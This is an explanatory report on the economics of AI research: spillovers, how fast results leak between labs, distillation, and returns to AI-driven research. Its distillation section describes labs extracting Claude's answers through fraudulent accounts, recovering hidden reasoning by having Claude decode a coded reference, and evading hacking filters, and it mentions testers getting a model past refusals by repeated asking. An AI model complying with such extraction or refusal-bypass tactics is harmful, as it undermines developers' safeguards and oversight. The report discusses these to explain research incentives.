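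The update, *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019), used data to 2015 for most measures and covered 1,985 American listed firms instead of 705. It estimated a return of 58% to society and 14% to the firm, meaning that an extra dollar of research added about 58 cents a year to output across the economy, of which the firm that spent it could expect 14 cents. An earlier version, *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, reports that the ratio between the two returns rose from about three to four. The ratio depends on the sample and the method, but in all of these versions the return to society is at least about twice the return to the firm.

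These returns are for all kinds of research and development, so they don't show whether basic research does worse. Companies' scientific publications provide some evidence. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018) found that publishing by scientists at large American companies declined between 1980 and 2006 in a range of industries. They also compared firms' market value with their stocks of publications and patents, and found that the value associated with science had fallen while the value associated with patents had held steady. Large firms still seemed to want the products of science, but not to keep the ability to do it themselves. Arora and colleagues thought it unlikely that the main explanation was companies doing the same research and keeping it secret.

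In *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (2021), Arora, Belenzon and Lia Sheer traced which patents cited about 800,000 corporate publications from 1980 to 2015. Companies went on to produce more research when their own patents cited their science, and less when rivals' patents did. The pattern fits the classic argument well, and it suggests that a company's investment in research depends on the balance between the two uses. The researchers do not claim to have shown cause and effect. A promising field could attract both more research from a company and more citations from its rivals.

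Several organisations may also have to develop a result from basic research before anyone can sell it. In *The Dual Frontier* (2017), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones connected 32 million papers to 4.8 million American patents through chains of citations and measured the shortest route. About 80% of papers that had received any citations led eventually to a patent, typically through two to four links. Another organisation can take over at each link. If the company that did the original work had a 50% chance of making each later advance, it would make all three advances in a three-link chain only one time in eight. Citations are an imperfect guide to influence, since inventors don't always cite the papers they use and sometimes cite ones they didn't use.

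### How far the evidence applies to AI labs

None of these studies covers companies like OpenAI or Anthropic. The spillover estimates are for listed firms with patents, and the latest data end in 2015. AI labs rely less on patents and more on secrecy, speed and scale, so a measure based on patents would miss many of the connections between them. AI labs also work on similar technology and sell similar products, which makes it hard to separate the benefit of learning from a rival's research from the harm of losing customers to that rival. A drop in publications would be weak evidence that a lab is doing less research, because the lab may have stopped sharing its findings with competitors.

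A lab can protect its research even when patents are weak. Cohen and Levinthal's survey data covered secrecy, lead time, practice at making the product, and sales and service as well as patents, and they rated each industry by whichever worked best. Frontier labs have large amounts of compute and many customers, so they can turn a discovery into revenue faster than a university or a small company. But labs that keep their results secret repeat one another's experiments. Nelson's objection to patents on science, that owners can shut out competing researchers, also applies to some extent to secrecy.

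A brief lead is worth more in near-term work because product cycles are short. If the 300 of value in the earlier example arises over one year instead of three, the lab breaks even with a lead of 24 days. Cohen and Levinthal don't count a leak as a spillover if the firm has already exploited its lead before rivals learn the result. Under these conditions, a better training recipe for the next model can easily pay for itself, even if every competitor has it six months later.

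A new learning method that stayed useful for ten years would be much harder to profit from. A three-month lead covers only 2.5% of that time and raises the lab's share of the value from 30% to 31.25%, still below the third it needs to break even before any discounting. Something similar happened with the Transformer, which Google's researchers developed. A large part of its value has gone to OpenAI, Anthropic and their customers. An early lead would be worth more if it made the lab's later research faster or won it customers who stayed.

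The small number of frontier labs has mixed effects. In Cohen and Levinthal's data, the correlation between protection from leaks and more research was stronger in industries dominated by a few firms, presumably because one firm's gain there is more likely to be another's loss. OpenAI's "code red" after the release of Gemini 3 suggests that the leading labs compete in this way. A leak therefore hurts a leading lab more than it would hurt a company in an industry with many competitors.

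Arrow also argued that a monopolist gains less from an invention because it partly replaces profits the monopolist already earns. Suppose buyers would take 100 units at a price of zero and one fewer for each extra dollar, and an invention cuts the cost of a unit from $60 to $50. The monopolist's profit rises from $400 to $625, a gain of $225. In a competitive industry, the inventor could license the invention for $10 on each of 40 units and earn $400. But Arrow treated a temporary lead that newcomers can overturn as closer to competition. That describes frontier labs better, since GPT-5 had arguably lost its lead to Gemini 3 Pro within four months.

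The case for absorptive capacity is stronger in AI than in most industries, because the field moves quickly, later results depend on earlier ones, and labs leave much of their practical knowledge unpublished. When OpenAI showed that reasoning models worked, its rivals could follow because they already had people doing related research. Z.ai's accounts suggest that a follower also has to run many experiments of its own. Open models and distillation (training one model on another's outputs) may weaken this motive for funding research by making some results easier to copy.

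Competition for customers can lead several AI labs to spend heavily on nearly identical improvements, perhaps more than those improvements are worth to society, while each spends too little on methods that all of them would eventually use. A high total research budget therefore doesn't refute the argument that labs under-invest in such methods.

Labs could share the cost of such work, but Cohen and Levinthal cite evidence that companies cooperate more often on mature technologies than on fast-moving ones, and that joint ventures set up for basic research come under growing pressure to produce short-term results. Each member also needs its own researchers to use what the venture finds. Arrow favored funding from governments and other bodies that don't depend on profit. The Allen Institute for AI is already funded this way, but it trained its 32-billion-parameter Olmo model on far fewer chips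 than a lab would need to test a new method at the scale of a frontier model.

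## How quickly do one lab's results reach the others?

Other labs usually match a frontier lab's released models within a year, and often within about six months. Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, four to eight months behind the best closed ones. That gives the leading lab time to profit from a better training recipe, but it is much shorter than the ten years a new learning method might stay useful.

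### Six channels

| Channel | What the receiving lab gets | What it must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | An idea, sometimes a full recipe | Data, engineering and tests at its own scale |
| Staff moves | Know-how, including what failed | Chips, and colleagues who can use the know-how |
| Open-weight releases | A finished ability and the model's design | Chips to run it, and a recipe for any successor |
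| Distillation | Part of a trained ability | A capable model to train, good prompts and compute |
| Study of a released model | Clues about the method | Experiments to test the clues |
| Knowledge that something is possible | A reason to search | Everything else |

Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling relation, but each lab still had to fit the curve to its own data and design. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, shared much more in January 2025, when it released its reasoning model R1 and described how it had trained the model.

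Researchers who change jobs can't take files with them, but they remember which experiments failed, which papers rarely report. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, used 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to trace AI workers moving among more than 16,000 American companies. Companies became more productive when they hired from firms that had invested in AI. The gain was two to three times as large as for traditional IT, after adjusting for the number of workers. Most of the benefit came from hires whose previous firms had few layers of management and experimented rapidly. The study covers companies in general, so the effect at frontier labs could be quite different.

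Open-weight releases mostly help labs behind the frontier, because the leaders seldom release the weights of their best models. Using an open-weight model can also take a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese lab Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

Knowing that a rival has succeeded can help a lab even if the rival keeps its method secret. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 without publishing its training method, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Suppose a lab can see ten ways to solve a problem, each costing $10 million to test, and thinks there is a 20% chance that one of them works. It will spend $91 million on average, which comes to $455 million per success. Once a rival has shown that one of the ten works, without revealing which, the expected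 cost of finding it falls by $400 million, to $55 million. A leak that names the method cuts the cost by another $45 million, to $10 million.

### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI measures how many months open-weight models lag behind the leading model, using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model at the time was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, up from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

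The average lag depends on what counts as catching up. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates them many times from random samples of the data, and treats an open model as having caught up if it scores higher at least 5% of the time. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the average lag rises to six months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open model released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, above the eight-month-old GPT-5 (150.0) but below the five-month-old Gemini 3 Pro (153.5).

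Epoch AI warns that even this may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading labs don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong forum post analyzing 17 benchmarks, supports the first point. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) have also made estimates, with AISI's published in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Epoch's *Open-weight models* has newer results on narrower tests.

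| Source | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| CAISI, April 2026 | A suite of benchmarks | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly, from photos | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
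| *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The Chinese model Kimi K3 seemed to catch up with American models. Within a day of its release, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one set of coding tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, concluded that China had caught up.

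On hacking tests, however, Kimi K3 was well behind leading US models. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it scored 32% on a test of writing attacks on a web browser's code, while the US models scored 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 achieved the most serious kind of attack in none of 41 tasks, while the US models achieved it in 20 on average. The testers had switched off the US models' safeguards, so the results compare the models' abilities rather than what customers can get them to do.

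The measured gap between developers also depends on the choice of scale. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) show in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that on any test with a maximum score, a gap between rich and poor developers must eventually vanish if both keep improving. On a scale without a maximum, such as the length of task a model can complete, the gap can last or grow. If one model is right 99% of the time and another 99.9%, their scores are almost equal, but the first makes ten times as many mistakes.

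None of these figures measures leakage directly. A follower may reach the same score by copying, by making the discovery itself or by using more compute. A leader may also have finished a model months before releasing it, which would make its research lead longer than the gap between release dates.

### The distillation of Claude

A lab can distil a stronger model by sending it prompts and training its own model on the answers. Labs routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Answers that include the stronger model's reasoning are especially useful, because the model being trained can learn the steps as well as the conclusion. The stronger model can also write practice tasks for reinforcement learning or grade the weaker model's attempts.

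In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of training their models on Claude's answers without permission. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the labs had used resellers and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and its answer. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic linked the accounts to the labs through internet addresses, payment patterns and details attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

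MiniMax mainly wanted Claude's skill at coding and using software tools. Anthropic caught the campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and also used it as a grader.

Collecting this material is cheap. If each of MiniMax's exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the total of 26 billion would cost about $1 million at $40 per million tokens. Long inputs would raise the cost, but $1 million is less than 1% of what MiniMax spent on research compute in the period that Denain and Wu studied. Resellers also charge Chinese users as much as 70% to 90% less than the official price, according to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026). They can do so partly because they sell records of their customers' exchanges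 to model developers.

By September the campaigns had grown. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further extraction by seven Chinese labs and gives minimum counts for five of them. The daily averages below are each count divided by the length of its period.

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
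| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Alibaba added an instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning, and used the results to train its Qwen models. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. The totals therefore overstate how much material was collected purely for training. SenseTime bought records of other people's exchanges. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a shell company that resold access to American models, apparently to collect exchanges.

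Some labs took training data from Claude, an American rival's model, and also used it for part of their own research. Alibaba used it to help with research on model architecture and to build training environments. Z.ai used it to filter data and judge its own models' outputs.

None of the three labs Anthropic accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In July Michael Kratsios, a US government technology official, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). China rejected the claim and insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*). Researchers quoted by Shen (2026, *AI experts blast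 US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*) objected that there was no evidence, and some pointed to Kimi K3's technical innovations.

Anthropic's September account is far more detailed, but it doesn't confirm what Kratsios said. Most of the Moonshot traffic it describes went to Opus models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes was by Z.ai. At the end of September, OpenAI separately accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Extraction probably took place, since two companies reported similar behaviour, but both compete with Moonshot, and Anthropic also uses the episode to argue for chip export controls. The companies' counts of exchanges don't measure how much the Chinese models improved.

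The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's weakness at hacking is a clue that it was trained on Claude's answers, since Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests and such a model would see few examples. But Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking, and Anthropic says Z.ai got around the same filters by switching from Fable to another American lab's top model and using an older Claude model to grade the answers.

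### Private methods, shared progress and compute

If leaks passed on everything, developers with equal compute would build equally good models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested how far this is true. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted this equation:

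log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

Using the log-odds of a score *y*, ln(*y* ÷ (1 − *y*)), keeps predictions between 0% and 100%. The period effect captures progress that all developers share, the developer effect captures methods private to one company, and the remainder captures what is specific to a single model. Dividing an effect by 0.79 and raising 10 to that power gives the equivalent multiple of compute. The effect for the last period is 0.69, so shared progress was equivalent to using 7.5 times as much compute.

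Across all the models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores. Depending on the sample, developer effects explained 14% to 34%, shared progress explained 3% to 10%, and 32% to 47% remained unexplained. Private methods therefore account for more of the difference between models than shared progress does. This is partly true by construction, because progress available to everyone at the same time can't explain a difference between two models released together.

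At the frontier, the best score rose from 30.2% (Llama 2 70B) in the first period to 84.6% (GPT-4.5) in the last, an increase of about 2.5 in log-odds. Compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and private methods 0.3, while model-specific factors subtracted 1.3. Private methods mattered much more for small models. The compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold, and private and shared advances contributed about equally to that fall.

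The frontier result in Mertens and colleagues' paper relies on a doubtful outside estimate that training GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10^27 operations. Epoch's most generous assumptions are that the training run used 100,000 chips for 165 days. Even at full theoretical speed, that many H100s would perform only about 1.4 × 10^27 operations in that time. A more realistic estimate of 2 × 10^26 would cut the contribution of compute from 2.9 to about 1.9, if the rest of the equation stayed the same. Compute would still matter most, and Mertens and colleagues found the same broad pattern when they left out all such estimates.

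The developer effects are also uncertain. OpenAI's models are estimated to be about ten times as compute-efficient as those of small developers, but the margin of error is so wide that the true advantage could be zero. The two largest estimates, for Nvidia and Microsoft, are both about 60 times. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text from OpenAI's models, so some of its "private" advantage may have come from OpenAI. The data also exclude reasoning models, which now lead the field.

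### How labs protect their results

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, with stricter reviews and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Followers trail leaders by roughly that long, so by the time a paper appears, a capable rival may already have found the result or something that works as well.

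The leading labs disclose little about how they trained their later models. Epoch's data include estimates of training compute for open-weight models from late 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7, but none for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. The labs still publish in some areas. Anthropic, for example, has continued to describe its interpretability methods in detail. These methods help outsiders study models but reveal little about how to train a stronger one.

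To counter distillation, Anthropic uses software to look for suspicious patterns across many accounts, and tries to trace the accounts to one organisation before banning them together. Claude also now gives users a summary of its reasoning instead of the original. Moonshot and DeepSeek still recovered the original for a time. Claude's replies contained a coded reference to it, which the labs pasted into a new session and persuaded Claude to turn back into text. Anthropic has since restricted changes to the messages that come before the reasoning.

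Uren doubts that enforcement can do much, because students, programmers and companies in China all buy from the same network of resellers. A lab can make copying harder, but if it sells answers to millions of people, some of those answers will reach its rivals.

### What fast leakage does to research

Fast leakage does the most harm to projects that take the longest to pay off. The project in the earlier example costs 100 and creates 300 in value. If that value arrived evenly over ten years, the lab would need an eight-month lead to break even, before any discount for the wait. Most of the estimated lags are shorter than that.

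If most frontier progress comes from scale, rivals gain less from learning a lab's method, because they can't use it fully without a comparable number of chips. The lab with the most chips then keeps much of the reward, which protects long-horizon research at the largest labs. A small lab doesn't have this protection, since a larger company could copy its one good idea and run it at greater scale.

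Leakage could be good for safety if protective methods spread as easily as abilities, but so far they haven't. Anthropic says a model distilled from Claude doesn't inherit its safeguards. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some hacking tasks, AISI's testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times. A lab can copy a published safety method if it wants to, but customers notice a missing ability sooner than a missing safeguard.

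Secrecy can lead labs to repeat each other's failures. If five labs each spend $20 million to discover that the same idea fails, the field spends $100 million on a result that one lab could have found for $20 million. Defences against copying also affect people who copy nothing. Anthropic has tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups because distillers often posed as such users. Outside researchers who want to study how Claude reasons now see only summaries of its reasoning.

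## Does AI research build on itself with rising or falling returns?

New AI methods build on old ones, but it is less clear whether the results speed up later research enough to offset the rising difficulty of finding the next improvement. Economists summarise this in one number, the returns to research, or r. If AI systems did the research themselves, progress would keep accelerating with r above 1 and slow down with r below 1. Estimates based on frontier labs' staff and compute put r close to 1, and small changes in disputed inputs can move the estimate to either side. Even if r is above 1, a shortage of compute for experiments could prevent acceleration.

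### The standard model

Most of this work uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones developed in 1995 to explain economic growth. Applied to AI, it links research input (R), such as the number of researchers, to algorithmic efficiency (A). Efficiency doubles when a lab can reach the same performance with half the compute.

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

The constant δ only sets the scale. The exponent λ describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. A lower λ means that some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder ideas become to find as efficiency rises. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that the field can make only once: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting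 the balance between model size and data, as Hoffmann and colleagues did.

Researchers can't observe λ or β directly, but they can estimate the ratio between them from the growth rates of efficiency (g_A) and research input (g_R). Both are log growth rates, so a quantity that triples in a year grows at ln 3, or about 1.10.

1. Taking logs of both sides of the equation gives ln g_A = ln δ + λ ln R − β ln A.
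2. The log of any quantity changes at that quantity's growth rate, so ln g_A changes at the rate λ g_R − β g_A.
3. On a steady path g_A is constant, so this rate is zero and λ g_R = β g_A.

Dividing both sides by β g_R gives the formula that most estimates use:

r = λ ÷ β = g_A ÷ g_R

If efficiency doubles each time research input doubles, r is 1. If efficiency quadruples, r is 2.

### When AI does the research

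Suppose AI systems running on a fixed stock of chips do all the research. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research, so R rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with A in the first equation makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ − β). Every gain in efficiency therefore raises the growth rate if λ is larger than β, which means r is above 1, and lowers it if λ is smaller.

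The table shows how long each doubling of efficiency would take if β were 0.5 and the first doubling took a year.

| Who does the research | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human staff of fixed size | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| AI, with r = 0.94 | 12 months | 12.3 months | 12.5 months | 12.8 months |
| AI, with r = 1.3 | 12 months | 10.8 months | 9.7 months | 8.8 months |

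Each doubling by the human staff builds on the earlier ones but takes longer, and the fourth takes almost three times as long as the first. The two AI cases are on opposite sides of the threshold but hardly differ at the start. After ten doublings, the next one would take about 15 months with r at 0.94 and about 4 months with r at 1.3.

With r at 1.3, the doubling times add up to about ten years, so the equation implies infinite efficiency by then. If β were 0.75, this would take about seven years. The data give r but not β, so they are better evidence for the direction of change than for its speed. Real research would run into limits that the equation leaves out. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that no number of brilliant researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes, because experiments take time and some discoveries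 have to come before others.

### Falling research productivity

Ideas become harder to find in most industries. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues (2020) measured research productivity, the growth rate that a given amount of research effort produces. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that steady growth has required ever more research in fields from agriculture to semiconductors. By the 2010s, doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s.

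Research productivity has probably fallen much faster in AI than in chips, where it fell about 7% a year. OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022. If efficiency has grown at a constant rate since then, each researcher's contribution to the growth rate has fallen by more than half every year.

Research productivity can fall even when r is above 1, because it falls whenever β is above zero and research effort is growing. Chip density doubled about every two years, a log growth rate of 0.35 a year, while research effort grew at about 0.07. That gives an r of about 5, higher than most estimates for AI. Chip progress still didn't accelerate without limit, because people did most of the research and the industry had to keep hiring more of them. Progress becomes self-sustaining only if its results also supply enough of the next round of research.

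### The disputed inputs

Ho and Whitfill estimate that training efficiency grows at about 1.10 a year and OpenAI's staff at 0.85. Dividing the first by the second gives an r of about 1.3. But researchers also need compute for experiments, which Cunningham and colleagues estimate has grown at about 1.10. Giving staff and compute equal weight raises the growth of research input to 0.975 and lowers r to 1.13. Tadepalli uses a lower figure for efficiency growth, 0.92, and that alone lowers r to below 1.

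| Growth of efficiency | Growth of research input | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 (3-fold a year) | 0.85, staff only | 1.29 |
| 1.10 | 0.975, staff and experimental compute equally | 1.13 |
| 0.92 (2.5-fold a year) | 0.975 | 0.94 |
| 1.10 | 1.15, with two-thirds of the weight on compute | 0.96 |

The last row uses Ho and Whitfill's own weights, which are based on how labs divide research spending between chips and people, and their faster estimate of compute growth at OpenAI, 1.3 a year. According to Tadepalli, their central estimate was 1.89 when they instead measured research input by the number of published papers on language models. Their estimate therefore falls above or below 1 depending on how they measure research input.

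Neither way of counting is very good. Counting papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections that the Transformer took from computer vision. Counting one lab's staff and chips leaves out what the lab learns from universities and rivals. Research input at universities has probably grown more slowly than at labs, so including it would raise r. The estimate of efficiency growth also comes mostly from models released before 2023, whereas the staff figures come from the hiring boom that followed ChatGPT.

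Estimates for other kinds of software are inconclusive. Tadepalli lists 0.83 for computer chess and about 1.2 for computer vision, both with wide ranges. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) expresses more confidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns, and gives a range of 1 to 4.

### How fast do methods improve?

For several years the standard estimate of algorithmic progress came from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They fitted a statistical relation between performance, training compute and date for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Algorithmic efficiency therefore grew 2.7-fold a year (a log growth rate of 0.99), which later papers often round to threefold.

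Anson Ho has since criticised this estimate himself, writing in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026) that it falsely assumed every lab had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could make the estimated progress as much as nine times slower. The estimate also misses most gains from post-training, including the move to reasoning models. Ho's best guess for progress across all of training is now about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

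Other estimates are even further apart. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds about 1.6-fold a year when the training data and model size stay the same. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold to 60-fold for 2023 to 2025, based on the models that reached a known level of ability with the least compute. The two estimates partly measure different things. Distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs without any new discovery about how to train models. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the original's abilities with 3% of the training compute.

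With research input growing at 0.975, r is about 0.5 if efficiency improves 1.6-fold a year and about 2.4 if it improves tenfold. The uncertainty about efficiency is therefore larger than the uncertainty about how to count researchers.

Better data may explain much of the progress. Ho notes that tenfold annual gains would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, although the two designs are not very different. Over time, labs have moved from raw web text to filtered and synthetic data, and they spend billions of dollars on data. If they buy much of their progress this way, a measure of research input that counts only researchers and chips is incomplete. Labs can mostly benefit from filtering web text only once, but AI systems might be able to keep producing new training tasks.

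### Large gains from a few ideas

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested where the gains had come from by training small Transformers, replacing modern components with older ones, and measuring how much extra compute the models needed. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. They also overlapped. Together with the switch from the LSTM, the leading type of language model before the Transformer, they made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

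The team then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. For both architectures, the avoidable part of the prediction error shrank as a power of compute, with exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. With those exponents, every tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the Transformer's advantage.

Extending the curves to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023 implies a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. The switch to the Transformer contributed 352-fold, a better balance between model size and data 3.7-fold, and all other changes combined only 2.6-fold. The first two changes account for 88% of the total on a log scale, and both produce larger gains at larger scales. At just 10^16 operations, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over a similar period.

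The total is very uncertain because the experiments used at most about 10^18 operations, while the 2023 models used more than 10^22. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals ranging from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. LSTMs might also have done better with more tuning, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers. The experiments left out data quality and post-training. The finding that a few changes account for most of the gain is more certain than the total because it held up in these tests, but it applies only to the changes the team examined.

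The rate of algorithmic progress is hard to define when efficiency gains depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger models that all use the same modern design, which activates only part of the network for each token. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at twofold. The design never changes, so all the apparent progress comes from using more compute.

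This could greatly reduce r for research on a fixed stock of chips. Tadepalli puts the part of the gain that doesn't depend on scale at 0.09 a year, which would give an r of about 0.1. That estimate is probably too pessimistic. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs may have found methods that work well at large scale because they expected to keep scaling up. If they had expected no more compute, they would have had more reason to look for methods that work well on small training runs, as university researchers already do.

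### Two estimates from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues, writing in September, set efficiency growth and research input growth both at 1.10, so r is 1. They then asked how much a better AI model must help researchers for progress to sustain itself. They measured ability on Epoch's Capabilities Index, where multiplying compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For research effort to double in response, each point must make research about 15% more productive.

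The actual figure since early 2025 is at most about 9%, based on Anthropic engineers' estimates of their own speed-up, which are probably too high. By these numbers, AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, though Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is growing. This conclusion depends heavily on r. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% estimate.

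Even when the condition holds, acceleration may not last. AI may be much better at improving some parts of training than others. If two necessary steps each use half the compute, cutting one to almost nothing only doubles overall efficiency, and the other step limits further progress. Some parts also have a natural limit. For example, code that already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast.

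Tadepalli's October paper separates two kinds of progress that the standard model combines. Efficiency is how much research AI can do per unit of compute on tasks it can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks it can perform. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research, and if only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks. Self-sustaining acceleration requires the returns on both to exceed 1.

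Tadepalli estimated capability growth from the length of task that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. That length has doubled about every four months since 2023. Combined with data on how much work lies in longer tasks, this gives returns of 3.45 for capability. For efficiency, the estimate is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because it depends on the ranges chosen.

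The efficiency estimate of 1.07 comes from dividing 0.92 by staff growth of 0.86. The 0.92 is a weighted average of four rates: 1.17 from the falling cost of running open models, 0.99 from Ho and colleagues, 0.92 from computer vision, and 0.09 for gains that don't depend on scale. Dropping the last rate and keeping the relative weights of the others would raise r to about 1.26. Efficiency growth is the most valuable input to measure better, because knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether acceleration occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Labs could help by publishing how much compute they need each year to reach the same performance.

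### Compute that AI can't supply

Tadepalli's model includes the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute for their experiments. This omission is large because experiments take up much of a frontier lab's research compute. If efficiency doubles, a lab can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, but it doesn't get twice as many chips for testing their ideas.

Suppose people and experimental compute matter equally, and AI can replace only the people. Doubling the number of researchers then raises research input by 41%. The condition for acceleration becomes:

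(1 − compute's share of research input) × r > 1

An r of 1.13 becomes 0.56, well below the threshold of 1. Ho and Whitfill give compute a share of two-thirds, which cuts r to a third of its value and puts all their estimates below 1. Of the two higher values of r in the earlier table, the estimate of 1.29 leaves out experimental compute, while the estimate of 1.13 leads to acceleration only if the supply of experimental compute also keeps up.

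This formula assumes that researchers can partly make up for a lack of compute, for example by choosing experiments more carefully. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far they can, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if researchers and compute are useful only in fixed proportions and above 1 if either can largely replace the other. They got 2.58 when they counted all research compute, which would imply that more researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. The estimate fell to roughly zero when they instead counted how many frontier-scale experiments the compute could be used to run, which would mean that extra researchers without extra chips would achieve almost nothing.

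The choice between these measures depends on whether useful experiments must grow along with the models. The evidence on scale suggests that some must, since a small test can miss the advantage of a method like the Transformer. A lab limited by compute can buy more chips, and better models bring in revenue to pay for them, so progress could still accelerate. This loop is slower than one that runs only through software, because chips and data centres take time to build.

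### Small projects and ideas that need scale

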